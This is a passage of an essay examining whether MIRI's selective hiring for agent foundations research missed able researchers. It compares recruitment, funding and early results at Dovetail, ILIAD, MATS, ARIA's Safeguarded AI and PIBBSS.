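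An AI model wrote the proposals, which concerned experimental AI safety work, where results usually arrive sooner than in agent foundations. There is little reason to expect first impressions of MIRI's problems to be more reliable. The finding about discussion favours MIRI's long workshops over quick interviews. But Baig and colleagues used agreement as their standard because they had no independent record of which proposals were better. If all the researchers had learned the same mistaken ideas, they would have agreed more without being more accurate.

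The same limit applies to more formal hiring tests. In 2026 MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, received about 2,200 applications for its summer cohort. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines whether an exercise meant to measure taste predicts how applicants are ranked. Such a test can make hiring more consistent, but to show that it picks better researchers, an employer would also have to compare scores with the quality of people's later work.

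MIRI could have made that comparison by occasionally hiring mathematicians who passed the technical tests but preferred different problems. For example, it could have given one such person a two-year post for every four researchers it hired in the usual way, then asked reviewers to compare their work without knowing who was which. With so few people the results would have been noisy, and in 2015 one such post would have used up a large part of MIRI's hiring for the year. By 2018 it had more money and was trying to hire ten people, so it could have afforded the post more easily. Without some record of such people's work, MIRI could conclude from its experience that few candidates combined mathematical skill with its taste, but not that the others lacked the ability to do alignment research.

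## What happened when other groups recruited for similar work

MIRI's records can't show whom it overlooked, but other groups have recruited mathematicians for alignment research since about 2022. These groups should have run into the same shortage if suitable people are rare everywhere, whereas those with different tastes should have found good people more easily if MIRI's taste was the obstacle.

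Far more people know about AI safety now than in 2015, so a good supply of candidates today would not prove that MIRI had one then. A shortage today would be stronger evidence that MIRI faced one too, because the supply was presumably even smaller when it was hiring.

### How many people applied

Dovetail is a small agent foundations group led by Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow. It advertised its first fellowship in September 2024, about three months after MIRI's team left. In *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair writes that he received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow came from an earlier project of his. Some applicants already belonged to the agent foundations and LessWrong community, while others seemed to be applying for anything vaguely connected with AI.

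Fourteen applicants is not many compared with the more than 170 who applied to MIRI's summer fellows programme in 2018, but Dovetail was new and offered a few temporary places at modest pay. Altair was "blown away by the quality of applicants" and wished he had more money to give out.

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, got a weaker response when she proposed a three-month mentorship programme in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025). Her research agenda uses the mathematics of learning to describe intelligence and alignment. She planned to accept two to four people but found "modest" interest, and asked readers what had held them back. The one person who answered had put off deciding until after a course on learning theory. Another reader had wanted to see the list of projects first, because applying would take a fair amount of time.

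The ILIAD conferences, for people working on the mathematics of alignment, had no trouble filling their places. ILIAD (2024) offered free tickets to a five-day conference in Berkeley for more than 100 people. Someone who was evidently an organiser told a disappointed applicant that there were many more applications than places. About 120 people attended, and ILIAD's 2026 announcement gave a planned attendance of 150 to 200.

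Agent foundations was only one of the five tracks listed for 2024. Another was singular learning theory, which studies how neural networks learn. The attendance therefore shows wide interest in the mathematics of alignment, but it doesn't show that MIRI had 120 possible recruits.

Programs that demanded more seem to have drawn less interest. ILIAD asked for a week of someone's time, while Kosoy asked for a summer from people who had already proved original theorems. The same would happen in almost any field, so these numbers are weak evidence of whether agent foundations is unusually short of able people.

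### What the recruiters asked for

Altair rejected some applicants because they were not really interested in agent foundations, their interests were too far from his, or they knew too little mathematics. He rejected others because their mathematics or careers were too advanced for him to help them. The field may need exactly such mathematicians, but a mentoring group has no obvious place for them.

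For its next fellowship, Dovetail (2025) asked for "mathematical maturity", meaning readiness to start research at the level of graduate mathematics. The fellowship was open to anyone from undergraduates to postdocs and required no other knowledge, since "no one is an expert in agent foundations". Dovetail's leaders said they had met many undergraduates who were ready, though all of them had gone beyond what their degrees taught. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost nobody has the technical skills, at least at the level Dovetail requires.

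Dovetail's selection process also took fairly little time and money. A successful candidate had three conversations totalling 2 hours and 20 minutes, and received £200 for spending six to ten hours on a research proposal. MIRI, by contrast, had told mathematicians to prove themselves by solving open problems without pay.

Kosoy set a higher standard. She wanted people with the skills of a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science, including experience proving non-trivial theorems, and planned to give applicants a mathematics test. But successful applicants would then have chosen a project from her list, typically writing a more rigorous explanation of an idea already in her agenda, so they could have relied on her judgement about what was worth proving. A critic in 2012 thought MIRI was planning to rely on Yudkowsky in the same way.

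MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, also has places for theorists. One of its autumn 2026 projects asks when one reasoner with limited resources should come to trust another, a question close to MIRI's older work on self-reference. The mentor, listed only as Abram, is almost certainly Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI. According to MATS, an applicant's fit for this project is "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill", or

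fit ≈ P × M.

Suppose we score mathematics and philosophy from 0 to 10 and multiply the two scores. Someone with 6 in both gets 36, while a superb mathematician with 10 in mathematics and 3 in philosophy gets 30. If we added the scores instead, the mathematician would score higher, 13 to 12. Multiplication favours people with a balance of skills, which MIRI also wanted.

The rule is approximate. Taken literally, it gives a mathematician with no philosophy a score of zero, but MATS says such a person could still be an acceptable fit, though they might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. Other theory mentors have different requirements. One, who studies how groups of agents model and threaten one another, lists no required qualifications and is looking for clear and curious thinking.

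Altair, Kosoy and Demski all had ties to MIRI, so they are not independent judges of its standard. If they value and overlook the same kinds of people as MIRI did, they could repeat its mistakes. Recruiters further from MIRI provide more independent evidence, but they were also recruiting for different work.

### Recruiters with different tastes

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has recruited theorists for a programme called Safeguarded AI. It has £59 million for the programme, according to ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*. The theorists are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write down:

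- a model of the part of the world in which an AI system will act
- a specification of what must and must not happen there
- a certificate proving that the system, acting in that modelled world, meets the specification.

A computer should be able to check the certificate quickly, even if finding the proof took a long time. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model, so much of the theory concerns how to describe uncertain and changing systems accurately.

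ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theorists at universities in Manchester, Kent and Tallinn. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a group with expertise in dynamical systems, category theory, type theory, proof theory and imprecise probability, which allows a range of probabilities instead of a single number. These subjects overlap considerably with those MIRI told its recruits to learn. According to Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, individuals, universities, companies and charities could all apply, though ARIA mainly wanted people based in the UK.

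ARIA's recruits show that academic logicians will work on AI safety if a funder gives them a suitable task and pays for it. They could also do the work at their own universities, whereas MIRI's most exciting projects required a move to Berkeley. But ARIA had already outlined the problem and needed people who could find good mathematics for a stated purpose, while MIRI also wanted help deciding what the problem was.

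ARIA has since shifted the programme towards a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and towards cybersecurity, but it has not changed the theorists' contracts, funding or objectives.

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, recruits even more widely. Its call for 2023 invited researchers in fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience, linguistics and sociology. That year it paired 18 fellows, typically doctoral students or postdocs, with 11 mentors. In its *Retrospective* on 2024, PIBBSS said that its fellows had become more senior and their research more sophisticated and complete. The work it singled out for praise was in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks.

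PIBBSS's experience suggests that established academics will work on AI safety for a summer if someone gives them a mentor and a salary. But few biologists or linguists could have done MIRI's mathematics, so PIBBSS's experience is weaker evidence than ARIA's about the supply of agent foundations researchers.

### Who had money

Dovetail paid for its first fellowship with a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Fellows earned $25 an hour, or $50,000 for a 2,000-hour year, the same salary Soares had used in his 2015 example of a failed search. At that rate, the whole grant would pay for 2,400 hours of research, a little more than one person's work for a year.

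By mid-February, Altair had spent about $24,000 on the four fellows, who had worked fewer hours than he expected. He planned to use the rest to extend the fellowship, and hoped to raise enough to employ people full-time for at least a year. But he found he could not keep up with four separate technical projects. With ten times as much money, he would have needed other people to supervise the extra researchers.

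A grant from ARIA later let Dovetail offer the equivalent of £36,000 a year and plan for about four to six people besides its two leaders. Fellows would start on ten-week contracts, and some would stay for a year. Dovetail was recruiting again in 2026, this time only in the UK, according to *Research Fellowship (2026)* (2026).

Kosoy cancelled her 2025 programme because she could not get funding. MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) lists a stipend of $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals. At that rate, stipends for four people for three months would have cost Kosoy $60,000. MIRI easily had that much in reserve but had ended its own work of this kind.

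Other funders paid for related work. In April 2025, PIBBSS received three grants totalling $1,686,290 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). Kosoy advised people who wanted her as a mentor to apply to PIBBSS instead.

Kosoy's programme stopped for lack of money before it was clear whether she could find enough suitable people. Altair did find people, and would have funded more if he could. Both cases suggest that agent foundations was short of money in 2024 and 2025, the reverse of what MIRI had said about itself in 2017.

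### What the recruits produced

Results are better evidence of ability than applications, but there are few results so far. In *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, Kosoy described the work of her first MATS scholars. In ILIAD (2025), ILIAD's organisers reported on the papers from their first conference.

| Programme | People | Results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail's first fellowship, after about three months | 4 fellows | Eight posts, two of them with small original results |
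| Kosoy's MATS scholars, winter 2022 | No figure found | Three public pieces of work and a better one still unpublished |
| ILIAD 2024 | About 120 attendees | Nine workshop papers |

Four of the Dovetail posts explained existing research and two gave opinions. Altair said the fellows had no papers because they did not yet have results worth publishing. In experimental work, someone can train a small model, test an idea and write a paper within three months, even if the idea fails. He thought useful progress in agent foundations took longer.

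He partly blamed himself, since he had not produced a research result of his own in three years. He had also let the four fellows choose different projects, which made it harder for them to help one another. But he mainly blamed the time newcomers needed to learn the background, which he put at about three months. Dovetail later estimated roughly six weeks.

Even six weeks is longer than MIRI's workshops or its 2018 summer fellows programme. If Altair is right about how long the background takes to learn, these events were too short to show how well a newcomer could do the research, and people who already knew MIRI's ideas would have looked better regardless of their ability.

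The ILIAD papers came from a larger group, and the organisers thought their overall quality was good. The organisers had been unsure whether they would get enough submissions, but they did. They asked each author to review two papers chosen at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. The process took more than eight months. For the next issue, the organisers planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and try to match papers to suitable reviewers.

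The most encouraging case is one of Kosoy's scholars, who came through an open application, learned the subject from a mentor and went on to a long-term position working on Kosoy's agenda. But one case is little evidence of how often this would happen, and Kosoy was judging people by how useful they were to her own research.

None of these programmes has publicly reported a result on the scale of logical induction. Most of their recruits had only a few months, so this does not show that they lacked the ability. But the programmes do not yet prove that MIRI overlooked many excellent researchers.

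### People MIRI knew and people it missed

Several people who had been at MIRI later became prominent in the wider field. Scott Garrabrant was an announced speaker for the first ILIAD conference, and ILIAD (2025) listed him as a confirmed attendee of the second. Demski and Kosoy have mentored newcomers at MATS, and Altair set up his own group.

But MIRI had hired these people or supported their work, so their success doesn't show whether it missed other good researchers. Evidence of a false negative would be a person MIRI rejected or never considered who then did good research in the field.

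John Wentworth is not among the research hires MIRI announced, but he spoke at the first ILIAD conference and led its track on how the different approaches fit together. Dovetail suggested that its fellows try to solve a problem he had posed with David Lorell, about when different observers will form the same concepts. So at least one person who was not on MIRI's staff could choose questions that other agent foundations researchers found worthwhile.

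Wentworth's case supports the claim that MIRI did not employ everyone with the right kind of judgement. He may never have wanted a job there, though, so it doesn't show that MIRI's hiring bar kept him out. Dovetail's interest is also not the same as recognition from outside the field.

Even if MIRI had rejected many people who could have become good researchers, they would be hard to find, because employers rarely publish lists of people they reject. Suppose that 5 per cent of the roughly 140 people MIRI turned away from its 2018 summer programme could have become good researchers. That would be seven people, more than MIRI's entire research team at the end of 2015. If most of them went into finance or another branch of mathematics, nobody would now connect them with MIRI.

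### Too few people to supervise

AI safety as a whole has had more applicants than it could take on. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 people, including hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented junior researchers and too few senior ones to supervise them. Even organisations with money hired cautiously, because a senior researcher can mentor only a few people well.

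These organisations therefore looked for people who could work almost independently from the start. They gave more weight to a recommendation from someone who had worked with the candidate than to publications, interviews or qualifications. Ordinary academic references were not much help, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

MIRI was in a similar position in 2015 because its three researchers had little time for recruits. The people Teichman interviewed also wanted research taste, which MATS called perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

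A shortage of supervisors may explain why MIRI hired people who agreed with it. A manager with enough time can redirect someone who chooses unpromising questions, but if nobody has that time, the employer needs people who will choose questions it likes without being told. MIRI could have had this motive even if it knew that people with other tastes were just as able.

MIRI's situation differed from that of the other groups in important ways. It was helping to create its subject, so in 2015 there were hardly any senior people elsewhere to hire as supervisors. There is also no evidence that it had many trained juniors waiting for mentors. Even after it had more money and staff, it chose to require a close match in taste. The lack of supervisors is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but not all of it.

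Selective hiring can also make this kind of shortage last. Suppose that every three years each senior researcher trains one junior who can then supervise others. After t years, a group that began with S₀ senior researchers would have

S = S₀ × 2^(t/3).

An organisation that started with three supervisors in 2015 and doubled that number every three years would have six in 2018, 12 in 2021 and 24 in 2024. Growth would probably be slower in practice, since people leave and some never become good supervisors. But an organisation that refuses to train anyone gives up this growth and has to wait for other groups to produce senior people.

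MATS described its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also had a stake in the conclusion, since it runs a training programme and asked for donations in the same report. In June 2026, when it advertised to a mailing list on discrete mathematics and algorithms, it called reducing AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, although its own summer programme had attracted about 2,200 applications. Both can be true if few applicants clear the bar, but then the claim of a shortage depends on whether the bar is set correctly.

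*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of writing on the subject, found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and that many take fewer people than they have room for. Reviewers have little time for each application, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. The author thinks that promising programmers and researchers may be rejected for fairly random reasons.

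An acceptance rate of 3 per cent does not mean that only 3 per cent of people are suitable. If someone applies to ten such programmes and has an independent 3 per cent chance at each, their chance of getting into at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Most will not have trained in agent foundations. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth wrote that his hopes for much faster progress on alignment were "basically dead", and compared the field to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On that view, thousands of new researchers could enter AI safety without relieving the shortage MIRI described.

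Some employers expect AI to make research taste more valuable. The people MATS interviewed said experienced engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accepted bad code. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research approaches to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine work. These predictions mainly concern software and experiments. MATS had not formally checked how well its previous report, from 2024, had held up.
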